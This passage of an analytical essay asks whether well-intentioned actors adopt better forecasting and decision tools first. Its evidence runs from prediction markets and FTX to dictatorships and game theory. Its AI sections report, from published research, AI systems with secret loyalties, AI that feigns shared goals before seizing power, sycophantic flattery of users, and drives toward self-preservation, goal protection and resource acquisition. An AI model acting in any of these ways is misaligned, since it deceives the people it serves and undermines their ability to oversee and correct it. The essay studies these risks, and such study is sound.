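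A more charitable explanation is that the market was not as good as its supporters believed. An earlier study had compared the market with ordinary intelligence reports by asking five outside analysts to turn the reports' wording into probabilities. The analysts had already forecast the same questions themselves, which may have influenced how they read the reports. Mandel (2019) argues in *Too soon to tell* that the study did not settle whether the market was more accurate. But if doubts about accuracy had been the main problem, more interviewees would presumably have raised them, and most of the 48% thought people needed to hear more about the tools' record.

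Readers will disagree about whether American intelligence agencies count as good actors, but either way, the case shows that an organization can want good forecasts even when its staff don't benefit from using them. A government with excellent aims can therefore fail to adopt a tool it paid to invent.

### Who uses public forecasts

Metaculus, Moss's example, offers a more direct test. *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (Asterisk, 2026), also by Schwarz, the site's former chief technology officer, reports that the site has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years "with minimal institutional impact". Moss may have been right that well-meaning people were the main users, but their early start did little good if they rarely changed what a ministry or a hospital did.

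The article also covers Kalshi and Polymarket, two public markets where people bet real money. Sports make up about 90% of the trading on Kalshi, while sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections together make up over 80% on Polymarket. Schwarz found 6,797 markets that could in principle be useful to somebody, and the best of them tracked risks such as wars. During the 2026 war with Iran, energy traders and shipping companies benefited most clearly.

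Prediction markets did much worse in public health. In 2021 Kalshi ran weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, much as experts had recommended, but they attracted only about $8,000 each, too little to be reliable. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one market gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass a certain level, which they then did. No hospital system or disease-tracking agency seems to have used the forecasts, whereas energy traders, who lose money quickly if they misjudge a war, found a use for these markets. This is the opposite of what one would expect from Gooen's claim, although energy traders are not bad actors and health agencies had other sources of forecasts.

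Some of the other quick adopters had worse motives, and they needed no encouragement from a professional network. Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) describes employees who bet on what they had learned at work. OpenAI fired a worker for it. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other businesses, and few had explicit rules about such bets. Insider bets aren't purely harmful, though, because they can make a market's price more accurate.

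### Management in public and private organisations

Prediction markets are a narrow test because so few organisations kept them. Ordinary management practices, such as setting targets, tracking performance and dealing with underperforming staff, also help organisations make better decisions. There is far more data on who uses them. Since 2002, the World Management Survey has scored these practices at more than 13,000 firms and 4,000 schools and hospitals in over 35 countries.

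Government-owned organisations score lower on average than others in manufacturing, hospitals and schools, even after the researchers adjust for size, country and other factors. The main reason is how they manage people. They often promote staff for length of service and seldom retrain or move those who keep performing badly. Among companies, multinationals and firms with many shareholders or private-equity owners tend to score well, while firms run by their founders or their founders' families tend to score badly.

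Ownership is a poor guide to value alignment, so these results are only weak evidence that the best-intentioned organisations are the slowest to adopt, which would count against Gooen's argument. A state-owned factory may pollute more than a private one, and a family firm may treat its town better than a multinational does. Unions and limits on managers' freedom may also explain why public employers reward staff differently, and some of those limits protect workers from unfair treatment. The survey does suggest that organisations adopt good practices more readily when their owners press them for results, but a public school can be devoted to its pupils and feel very little of that pressure.

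### Early adoption and lasting advantage

Even if good actors adopt a tool first, their advantage may not last. If a charity gets the tool three years before a cartel, and both then use it equally well for 27 years, the charity has an advantage for only three of those 30 years. The head start matters much more than this only if the advantage grows or becomes permanent.

In business, an early lead in adopting better tools is hard to keep. Yagudin and colleagues note that a company that found prediction markets very useful would struggle to keep that secret, because employees change jobs. Early adopters may even help later ones by finding bugs, writing manuals and publishing results that anyone, including a cartel, can read for free.

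Some leads do last, because an actor that makes better decisions for three years may gain money and allies that it keeps after its rivals catch up. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, an essay from the research group Forethought, describes the danger that whoever has the best AI tools for working out what is true could turn better information into profits or political power, and use these to stay ahead. Trust can also lock in an early leader, because people adopt tools they trust and trust tools that many others have adopted. A mediocre or manipulative tool that arrives first may therefore be hard to replace. Both effects would reward early actors equally, whether they were good or bad.

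AI may also weaken the reasons to expect good actors to adopt better tools first. Forethought gives the example of tools that track misinformation, which currently take editorial judgement and knowledge of the subject to build. Responsible groups tend to have more of both. As AI systems take over more of the development work, computing power becomes the main constraint, and an irresponsible group can buy that as easily as a responsible one. The advantage in skilled staff that Drescher describes weakens too, since a cartel that can buy a forecast for a few dollars doesn't have to persuade a forecaster to work for it. Money will matter more, which helps governments and large charities but also hedge funds, already among the quickest buyers of AI forecasts.

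### FTX and the problem of recognising good actors

Gooen's claim is useful only if somebody can tell who the good actors are, which can be hard. Sempere's example of a company with altruistic founders was FTX, and one of those founders, Bankman-Fried, was convicted of fraud less than three years later. In the same exchange, Drescher wrote of being "quite enamoured of FTX at the moment", and half an hour later, in a different reply, gave the warning about narcissists who recruit good people by appealing to their morality.

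In 2021, FTX would have looked like strong support for Gooen's view. It was run by self-described altruists and had adopted better tools early. That year, Yagudin and colleagues named it as one of perhaps two prediction markets with enough trading for a company to insure itself against a risk. Anyone who had counted FTX as a good actor that adopted early would have had to reclassify it as a bad one a year later, and because FTX was so large, that change could have outweighed the evidence from many small charities.

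This is only one case, and people remember it because it was spectacular. Most organisations that say they want to do good are not frauds. The mistake was understandable, since outsiders could see the founders' promises and their friends but not what the company did with its customers' money. However, anyone trying to identify good actors from the outside faces the same problem. Dishonest people have the most to gain from looking altruistic, so errors are likely to be worst where someone is handling a great deal of money. The staffing mechanism has the same weakness, because skilled people who avoid harmful employers can avoid only the ones they recognise.

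*How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) argues that FTX's collapse undermines the idea of relying on well-intentioned individuals, and that institutions should keep risk-taking in check. *It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?*, a critique from the EA Forum, says that a community's judgement depends less on training individuals to reason without bias than on its membership, organisation and norms. It also criticises how effective altruists use the term "value-alignment". If the critique is right about judgement, early adoption of Bayesian reasoning is weak evidence that a community makes good decisions, and even weaker evidence that it has good values.

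### How strong the link would have to be

Even a very weak link between values and adoption could matter a great deal. Suppose there are 300 hospital networks, 300 trading firms and 300 cartels, each with the same power and aims as its counterpart in the earlier example. Power multiplied by alignment is 2 for a hospital network, 0.6 for a trading firm and −1.8 for a cartel. If the tool improves every adopter's decisions by the same amount, its effect is proportional to the sum of these numbers across adopters.

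| Uptake | Hospital networks | Trading firms | Cartels | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, evenly spread | 30 | 30 | 30 | +24 |
| 10%, slightly more cartels | 23 | 30 | 37 | −2.6 |
| 10%, slightly more hospitals | 37 | 30 | 23 | +50.6 |
| 90%, evenly spread | 270 | 270 | 270 | +216 |
| 90%, as many cartels as possible | 210 | 300 | 300 | +60 |

When only one organisation in ten has the tool, swapping seven hospital networks for seven cartels turns a benefit into a harm, and swapping them the other way doubles the benefit. Either swap corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.06 in magnitude between adopting the tool and doing good across all 900 organisations. Once nine in ten have the tool, the total effect is positive even under the worst possible pattern of adoption, because at least 210 of the 300 hospital networks must have it too. That result depends on the average organisation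 doing more good than harm, and on every organisation gaining equally from the tool.

To have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, researchers would need data on about 2,000 organisations, including how powerful each one is and how much good or harm it does. The World Management Survey is large enough, but ownership can't stand in for value alignment. The other evidence covers only a few dozen companies, one country's intelligence agencies, some public markets and a movement that was the original example. It would easily miss a link strong enough to matter, in either direction. It does count against a strong link, because hospitals and health agencies should have stood out somewhere in these records if good actors were dramatically quicker to adopt better tools.

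Vaintrob's assumption that adoption is roughly random therefore seems the best default, with Drescher's point about incentives as the best guide to exceptions. The risk of losing money or a job over a wrong forecast is a better predictor of who will use a new forecasting tool than good intentions are. The order of adoption should matter fairly little in the long run if a tool will soon be cheap and widespread. It matters much more if the tool lets its early users gain power over everyone else, and relying on good actors to get such a tool first would be reckless.

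## Can harmful regimes and conspiracies use tools that need honest information?

Even if good actors don't adopt better tools first, bad actors may benefit less from them. Many collective tools work only when people tell each other the truth, and members of a cartel or a dictatorship often have good reasons not to. Drescher suggested in the 2020 thread that each person added to a harmful project is another who might report it, and that a narcissistic leader may reject a system that can contradict them.

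### Whistleblowers

Suppose each member of a price-fixing ring independently has a 2% chance of going to the police in any year. The chance of exposure each year is about 10% for a ring of five, 33% for a ring of twenty, and 64% for a ring of fifty. A hospital can ask fifty staff to forecast next winter's admissions without this risk, so a tool that needs many participants is more useful to the hospital than to the ring.

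But the first few members of a crowd provide most of the benefit. If people's errors are independent, averaging five forecasts removes 80% of a single forecaster's average squared error, and averaging twenty removes 95%. The ring can therefore stop at five and get most of the accuracy with less than a third of the risk.

Drescher also noted that the risk depends on how a group organises itself, since terrorist cells may not worry much about whistleblowers. A cell member can betray only the few people they know. A conspiracy can also hire outsiders for parts of the work that look harmless. For example, a consultant can forecast demand for cement without knowing that the clients have agreed to divide up the market.

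Whistleblowers also need somebody to report to. An employee of a cartel can go to the police, but an officer in a dictator's secret police can't. The argument therefore applies much better to conspiracies in countries with working courts than to governments that commit their crimes openly.

### Leaders who dislike contradiction

A shared model can show everyone in a group that the leader's favourite plan will probably fail. Drescher thought a narcissistic leader might see this as a threat and never adopt the tool, but also saw how it could appeal to such a leader. If the system reports only the group's combined view, a leader who controls the group can use it to override individual dissenters.

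Good actors can dislike bad news too. Google's managers and American intelligence officials also neglected forecasts that could embarrass them. Vanity therefore gives good actors an advantage only if bad actors are vainer, or if bad actors' staff have more to fear from speaking up. The staff's fear is probably more important, because a dictator who wants the truth may still be unable to get it.

### The dictator's information problem

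Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observes that a dictator can't tell whether people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. His example is the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent Nero every prize they had for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen to music. Wintrobe thinks this ignorance makes powerful rulers insecure. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, and the more reason he has to worry about what they are thinking.

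Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. In their model, people always cheer a popular ruler, and they cheer an unpopular one with probability *q*, which rises with repression because people hide their views. If the ruler had a chance *p* of being popular before anyone cheered, the chance afterwards is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*)

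The ruler and the opposition can both work this out. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise the security forces. Mobilising them is expensive but always keeps him in power. If he doesn't, the opposition can challenge him, but it wins only if he is unpopular. Repression makes mobilising cheaper because the forces are already on the payroll.

In this illustration, the ruler starts with a 40% chance of being popular, and the opposition challenges him if it thinks he is more than 30% likely to be unpopular. The burden of mobilising is measured as a share of what holding power is worth to him.

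| Regime | People cheer an unpopular ruler | Cost of mobilising | Chance that a ruler who hears cheers is popular | What happens after the cheers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% of the time | 80% | 77% | He doesn't mobilise, and nobody challenges him |
| Moderate | 50% | 50% | 57% | He gambles on the cheers and loses power 43% of the time |
| Severe | 90% | 10% | 43% | He always mobilises, often for no reason |

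So Wintrobe was only partly right. A severely repressive ruler knows least about his popularity, but he keeps power by treating everyone as a threat. A moderately repressive ruler has the most to fear. Gehlbach and colleagues compare him to Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator who was visibly shocked when a crowd jeered his speech in Bucharest in December 1989 and who was dead within four days.

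With an accurate private poll, the moderate ruler in the model could learn whether the cheers were sincere, mobilise only when he was unpopular, and never lose power. But people would have to answer the poll honestly, and they may fear the pollster as much as the police.

Partly free elections offer a way round this. A ruler who allows some opposition candidates and perhaps some foreign monitors can win a result that his opponents partly believe, so they leave him alone even though he sometimes wins through fraud. The published version of *Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) concludes that managing information this way can allow more repression. This result comes from a model, but it is a good reason not to assume that honest information makes regimes gentler.

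### Loyal advisers and competent ones

A ruler also needs honest advice from the people around him, but some of them could replace him, so he faces a choice between loyalty and competence. Gehlbach credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin's *Dictators and Their Viziers* with the first model of this choice in autocracies. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two calls it a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but isn't meant for precise forecasts.

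A well-informed minister is better at judging which plots will succeed. Suppose plotters approach a minister, and half of all plots have an 80% chance of success while the other half have a 20% chance. Compared with staying loyal, he gains 100 by joining a successful plot and loses 150 by joining a failed one. If he can't tell strong plots from weak ones, he would lose 25 on average by joining, so he stays loyal. If he can tell them apart, he expects to gain 50 from a strong plot, so he joins it.

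Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, gives a different reason for the same choice. Subordinates have different prospects if the dictator falls. An able finance minister might well find a good job under the next ruler, so he has less reason to take risks for the current one.

Both arguments apply to forecasting tools as well as to people. An accurate forecast of whether the regime will survive the year could turn the first kind of minister into the second. If all the ministers can see it, each also knows that the others have seen it, which makes a plot easier to organise. A dictator therefore has a sound reason, apart from any vanity, to keep such a tool from his cabinet.

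The trade-off is much weaker for people who couldn't overthrow the ruler. A statistician who predicts the wheat harvest is no threat, so the ruler can hire the best one available.

### Village elections in China

Autocracies have sometimes managed to use tools that rely on ordinary people's honest judgement. *The Rise and Fall of Local Elections in China* (Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues, 2021) examines why the Chinese government introduced village elections in the 1980s and 1990s and later weakened them.

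China had about 700,000 village governments, and higher officials couldn't check whether village officials were doing their jobs. Peng Zhen, a senior supporter of village elections, said of them, "Can we supervise them? No, not even if we had 48 hours a day." Villagers could easily see whether their chairman had repaired the irrigation ditches or rented the village's land to his friends. The government let them elect the chairman, but the Communist Party still appointed a party secretary in each village.

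The researchers collected records from 217 villages covering 1986 to 2005. Villages had no say in when their elections began, and within each province the timing was unrelated to their income, size or earlier policies. The researchers could therefore compare changes in villages that had started holding elections with changes in those that hadn't yet.

| Yearly outcome per village | Average | Effect of elections |
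|---|---|---|
| Public works that villagers paid for, such as roads and schools | 94,600 yuan | +166,000 yuan |
| Village land leased to businesses, a common source of corruption | 7.4 hectares | −4.1 hectares |
| Exemptions from the One Child Policy | about 0.5 | about +0.1 |
| Chance of the state permanently taking village land | 2% | −1.3 percentage points |

The two land results fall just short of statistical significance even by a lenient standard, but the four results together are very unlikely to be due to chance. Funding from higher levels of government didn't change when elections began, so extra funding probably doesn't explain the improvements.

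The government got better local services and probably more trust. People who were 25 or younger when elections reached their county later trusted local officials more than older people did, but their trust in neighbours, doctors and strangers was no higher. In return, the government lost some control over policies that villagers hated. It could use the villagers' knowledge only by giving them power over the chairman, and they used that power to protect themselves.

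This arrangement didn't last, because from the early 2000s county governments began to approve villages' spending and send officials to keep watch. The elected chairmen lost more authority in counties whose revenue was growing faster relative to their economies. For a village close to the county seat, a typical rise in revenue (one standard deviation) went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the number of important decisions the chairman could sign alone. The fall was about a third smaller for a village a typical distance further away, where direct supervision costs more.

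This is weaker evidence than the comparison of election dates, because counties didn't grow richer at random. But the pattern remained when the researchers accounted for county size, the village's economic importance and the county party secretary's chances of promotion. It suggests that the government shared power with villagers while it needed their knowledge, then took some of that power back once it could afford to supervise village officials itself.

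### Digital surveillance

Elections let people decide together, but a ruler can also collect information without giving anyone a say. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, examines what happened when Chinese police got better at collecting information this way.

Xu argues that a ruler who can't identify his most determined opponents has to keep everybody fairly content, for instance through welfare. Suppose a town of 1,000 people contains ten who would organise a protest. Welfare costs $100 a person, or $100,000 in total, and each arrest costs $2,000. If only one arrest in twenty catches an organiser, the police must arrest 200 people to catch all ten. That costs $400,000, so welfare is cheaper. If surveillance raises the rate to one in two, they need only 20 arrests, which cost $40,000. In this example, repression is cheaper than welfare once more than one arrest in five catches an organiser.

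Xu used the Golden Shield Project to test the theory. Its first phase linked police databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. When someone on a blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to present a petition, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. A later phase added street cameras. Places completed the work at different times, so Xu could compare how they changed.

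Counties in areas that finished the first phase early later spent between 3.6% and 11.6% more on public security, depending on the method. Counties in the camera pilot arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year than other counties, which Xu describes as almost a doubling because the average was 0.13. Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance, and they had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they otherwise would have, but there was no clear effect on school enrolment.

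Security budgets also pay for ordinary policing, and lists of political prisoners are incomplete. By 2017, arrests in the pilot counties had fallen back to the level in other counties, perhaps because the police had already jailed most activists or because people had learned to hide. Even so, two separate measures of repression rose, and arrests in the pilot and other counties had followed almost identical trends before the last group of pilot counties got cameras.

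The Golden Shield isn't a collective decision-making tool, because the people it watches have no part in the decisions. This probably explains much of the difference between the two Chinese cases. Villagers volunteered what they knew about their chairman because they could use it to replace him, while the cameras collected information from people who gained nothing by giving it.

However, a tool can move from one group to the other. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela compiled a list of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office and distributed it throughout the bureaucracy in a program called Maisanta. Xu cites research finding that the earnings of people listed as opponents then fell by 5%. Anyone who remembers such a list has good reason to lie in the next official survey or consultation.

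### AI advisers and AI soldiers

AI could remove some of these obstacles. An AI adviser has no family for the ruler to threaten and no career to protect under his successor. It may therefore be able to warn him that the crowd is about to turn on him when no minister would dare. Better judgement made the plotting minister in the example more dangerous, but it wouldn't do that to an adviser with no ambitions of its own.

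Conspirators also benefit, because software can replace some of the people they would otherwise have to trust. A group of five could have several AI models criticise its forecasts without adding a sixth member. The company that runs the models might notice the questions, but it wouldn't see them if the group ran a model on its own computers.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, takes this argument much further. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom might refuse an order, go on strike or warn the public. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI could do these people's jobs while obeying a single person, so someone planning a coup would need few or no human supporters. It adds that plotters wouldn't need to automate the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the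 plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

They describe two other routes. The head of an AI company might secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people might have sole access to the best AI for planning, hacking and designing weapons, and use it against everyone else. The second is closest to the worry about decision-making tools. If many groups had equally good systems, they could keep each other in check.

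These arguments depend on AI outperforming the best human experts at tasks such as military strategy, and the first two also depend on governments or armies putting it in important positions. Robots that can fully replace soldiers are much harder to achieve than an AI adviser that runs on a laptop, so AI will probably reduce the need for honest advisers well before it reduces the need for obedient troops.

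AI staff might also defect, for example because their developers trained them to refuse illegal orders. If AI systems can have secret loyalties, a dictator also has to worry that the company that built his adviser may be able to control it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also consider systems that only pretend to share their user's goals, and which might help with a coup and then take power themselves. A ruler could therefore still have to choose between loyalty and competence, and might prefer a weaker system that his own people built to a better one from a company he doesn't trust.

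### Rulers who train their AI to flatter them

A ruler may also ruin a good AI adviser by rewarding it for the wrong answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. A dictator who rates his adviser's answers could unintentionally train it to flatter him, and his staff may be too frightened to correct the problem.

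Censorship can do similar damage. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and the chatbot released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 wouldn't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. An official who relied on such a chatbot to explain why people protest might get a poor answer. But the rules exempt systems that aren't offered to the public, so a government can censor the AI its citizens use and keep a less censored one for itself.

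Even an uncensored system needs good data. If people praise the government online because they are afraid, their posts can mislead an AI just as their cheers can mislead a ruler. Records of what people buy, where they travel and whom they call are harder to fake. AI will therefore probably help rulers whose people fear them more with tracking individuals than with learning what the public thinks of a new policy.

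Flattery and censorship will probably make some regimes' tools worse, but a ruler who understands this can avoid much of the damage. He can score competing tools on events he doesn't control, such as election results abroad, and keep the one that predicts them best. This is much easier than persuading a minister that it is safe to speak freely.

### Which tools work under secrecy or fear

Deliberation is probably the hardest tool to use under fear, because people have to disagree openly with someone who can punish them. It can still work on subjects where the rulers don't much mind the answer, which may be one reason it is popular in China. A prediction market on the regime's own projects has a similar weakness, because even if traders could bet anonymously, they would have to believe that the regime wasn't recording their names. Shared models are risky for conspirators because they put the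 plan in writing, where any contributor can copy it.

Under a dictatorship, it is much easier to make forecasts about the outside world than about the country itself. An analyst can usually estimate a foreign harvest or a rival army's strength without criticising anyone at home, and events will show who was right. A regime that is badly informed about itself can therefore still be a danger to its neighbours, because it can be well informed about its enemies, as Japan was before it attacked Russia in 1904.

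Negotiation and verification aids can also work in secret, because they need only a few people, each with a selfish reason to check on the others. Members of a cartel can often do this by watching each other's published prices. Surveillance doesn't need willing participants, and AI forecasts need very few. The obstacles Drescher described therefore give real protection against tools that depend on many candid people, but a five-member cartel running AI forecasts on its own computers can avoid most of them.

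## Should better reasoners come to share instrumental values?

If better reasoning made bad actors behave better, it would matter much less who gets the tools. Gooen thought it might to some degree, because many values are instrumental and actors can be wrong about how to achieve their ends. Three claims could support this hope. Suppose two fishing companies share a lake. One owner wants money to build a chapel, and the other wants it for racehorses.

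- Actors who agree on the facts will agree on the means. Both owners learn from a better model of the lake that the fish will soon die out, so both want the total catch to fall.
- Actors with different ends will find that cooperation pays. Each owner would still rather the other did the cutting, but they work out that keeping to a quota beats racing for the last fish.
- Reasoning changes the ends themselves. One owner thinks hard about what fish can feel, decides that their suffering matters, and closes the business.

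Gooen's remark mainly concerns shared facts and cooperation, which don't require anyone to become a better person. Both can still improve value alignment, because alignment depends on the aims an actor acts on. A company that stops dumping waste because it expects to be caught is better aligned for as long as it expects that.

### Agreeing on the facts

Agreeing on the facts can settle many arguments. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A model they both trusted might end the dispute.

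But the lake model could also show that there are only enough fish for one company. Both owners would then have learned the same fact, and each would have a new reason to ruin the other. Immanuel Kant recounts an old joke about this kind of agreement, in which King Francis I of France says he wants the same thing as his rival, the Emperor Charles V, when both want Milan.

### When cooperation pays

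Now suppose that the lake can support both companies if they show restraint. The table gives one company's yearly profit in millions of dollars.

| | The other keeps to the quota | The other overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the quota | 3 | 0 |
| Overfish | 5 | 1 |

In any single year, overfishing pays better whatever the other company does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But the owners meet again every year. Suppose each keeps to the quota until the other breaks it, and then overfishes forever. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much next year's profit counts compared with this year's. The two courses are then worth

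keep to the quota: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

break it now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Keeping to the quota is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 1/2. The discount factor δ also includes the chance that both companies will still be there next year. An owner who values next year's money at 90% of this year's and sees a 60% chance that both companies will still be there has a δ of 0.54 and should cooperate. If that chance falls to 50%, δ is 0.45 and the owner should cheat.

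Tools can make cooperation easier by exposing cheating sooner. If cheating goes unnoticed for two years instead of one, the condition becomes δ² ≥ 1/2, so δ must be at least 0.71. Better monitoring therefore lets less patient owners keep an agreement. Software that could match a price cut overnight likewise makes it easier for the two shops to cooperate.

Good reasoning isn't enough for cooperation, though. If each owner expects the other to overfish, overfishing is the best reply however patient they are, and even two brilliant owners could keep doing it for years. A good forecast can even destroy cooperation. If both learn that the lake will dry up in exactly ten years, neither has anything to lose by cheating in the tenth year. Since both will cheat then anyway, neither has a reason to behave well in the ninth, and so on back to the present. Drescher listed this among the ways clearer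 knowledge might backfire, noting that players sometimes cooperate only because they don't know which round is the last.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that cooperation can be rational even between people who deal with each other only once. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser does whatever best serves its interests at the time, so it breaks an agreement whenever doing so benefits it. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with people it expects to keep them too, and acts like a straightforward maximiser with anyone else.

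The obvious objection is that it would be better still to look like a constrained maximiser and cheat. Gauthier's answer was that people are "translucent", meaning that others can guess their dispositions imperfectly but better than chance. Suppose a share *r* of the population are constrained maximisers. Two of them recognise each other with probability *p*, and a straightforward maximiser fools one of them with probability *q*. With the payoffs from the lake, their average results are

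constrained: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward: 1 + 4*rq*

If half the population are constrained, *p* is 80% and *q* is 20%, the constrained get 1.7 on average and the straightforward get 1.4. If *q* rises to 40%, the constrained get 1.6 and the straightforward get 1.8. So whether honest people do better than cheats depends on how well people can spot a cheat. Honest people would benefit from a tool for checking other people's records, but a tool for faking records would help cheats.

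Bostrom describes a case in which an artificial agent's interest in cooperating gives it a reason to change its final goals. An agent that misses out on good deals because nobody trusts it could adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let others verify that it has done so.

Gauthier's argument protects only those who have something to offer or withhold. He accepted that animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Allen Buchanan objected in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990) that people are owed justice whether or not they can contribute anything. The owners' quota saves some fish, but only because the companies need fish left to breed, and it does nothing for anybody who will live by the lake after the companies have gone.

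Better reasoning may even make things worse for the weak. A company that has treated a poor village fairly out of a vague fear of trouble might realize that the villagers can't cause any, and stop treating them fairly.

### Abundance

Rivals may have more reason to cooperate if they expect cooperation to make them much richer. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made this argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. Taking a rival's share can be tempting when there is little to gain by working together, but if cooperation would make everyone vastly richer, the rival's share adds little by comparison, and trying to take it puts the gains from cooperation at risk.

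Suppose two governments have equal resources, and peace would multiply the resources of both. One considers seizing everything, but if it fails, it keeps only what it has today. The table shows how likely success must be for the attempt to be worthwhile. In the middle column, each doubling of resources is worth the same to the government, so extra wealth matters less and less. In the last column, each extra unit is worth the same.

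| Peace multiplies resources by | Each doubling is worth the same | Each extra unit is worth the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 43% |
| 1,024 | 91% | 50% |

If extra wealth matters less the richer a government gets, great abundance makes the gamble unattractive unless success is almost certain. If extra wealth always matters equally, the government should gamble whenever its chances are better than even, however rich peace would make it. Abundance also doesn't deter a government that mainly wants to be richer than its rival.

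Forethought thinks such wants could become common. Some people might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect galaxies for their own sake. Wealth also doesn't seem to make people generous. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is only weak evidence about a much richer world, but it suggests that abundance does more to reduce the temptation to fight than to improve people's goals.

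Somewhat selfish people can do a lot of good if they act together. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses things that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose that 1,000 rich people can each spend a million dollars on either a bigger yacht or fighting a disease. The yacht is worth 1 to its owner, while each million spent on the disease is worth 0.01 to every one of the 1,000. Nobody will give up the yacht alone, but if they all agree to fight the disease instead, each gives up 1 and gains 10. A tool for making such agreements could do a lot of good without changing what anybody wants.

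People can also trade over moral aims. Someone who cares about fish could pay the two companies to leave part of the lake alone, which would give the fish some of the protection they lack under Gauthier's argument. But the companies might then demand more money by threatening to treat the fish worse. Forethought considers such threats a serious danger because carrying out even a few could destroy much of the gains from trade.

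### When everyone wants the same resources

A well-known argument about AI also concerns agents with different ends that want the same means, but it predicts conflict. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. He argued that almost all such systems would protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. In *rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), he gives the example of a robot that wants only to play good chess. More computing power would help it, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

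Bostrom calls the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He lists five things that agents with almost any final goal would find useful: survival, keeping the same final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Since better reasoning is on the list, almost every actor has some reason to want a good forecasting tool, so high demand for one is very weak evidence of what its customers value.

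Bostrom also warns that it is dangerous to rely on instrumental values to keep an AI safe, and this applies directly to Gooen's hope. An AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi might behave well for as long as that helps it calculate, but it would stop behaving well at once if it found that it could calculate more digits by destroying humanity. Likewise, either fishing company will keep to the quota only until cheating becomes profitable.

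### Would random agents seek resources and power?

Several philosophers doubt that instrumental convergence is as strong as Bostrom suggests. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but most don't try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail.

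To test the thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. For every way the world could turn out, we expect Sia to like it equally well, and learning how much she likes one outcome tells us nothing about the others. If Sia has only two options, she is then just as likely to prefer either of them. But Gallow finds three biases in other kinds of decision:

- Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. She might love or hate a certain outcome, while her likes and dislikes partly cancel out across a lottery. A certain outcome is therefore more often the best option on the list, and also more often the worst.
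- She tends to keep her present desires. Suppose that she can choose between two prizes with her present desires, or change her desires and definitely take the first prize. If her liking for each of the three possible results comes from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.
- She tends to keep her options open. If she can take a prize today or wait for nine others, today's prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she usually waits.

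Gallow doesn't find a general bias towards survival, resources or better technology. A preference for having more choices later can even endanger survival. If the safe option leaves no further choices, but surviving a round of Russian roulette brings another choice, Gallow's hypothetical agent, Sia, will usually play roulette.

These results are proofs about an agent with random desires. Real governments and companies are very different, because they all need money and staff, and we know quite a lot about what they want. So rival companies may still fight over a lake, even though the proofs show that instrumental rationality alone doesn't make every agent greedy.

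In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also considers agents with random goals but finds more truth in the thesis. Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the better position widens the range in every direction, as a large sum of money roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it. This also gives agents a reason to survive, because a living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing.

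Gallow and Tarsney disagree partly because Gallow lets Sia care about the choice itself. For example, she may dislike interrupting her calculations to collect resources. Tarsney's main model counts only final outcomes, though Tarsney notes that an agent might be averse to seeking power. Tarsney's assumption seems closer to the truth for most companies when the resource is money, since they rarely mind having more of it. It is less accurate for a government that would find conquest shameful.

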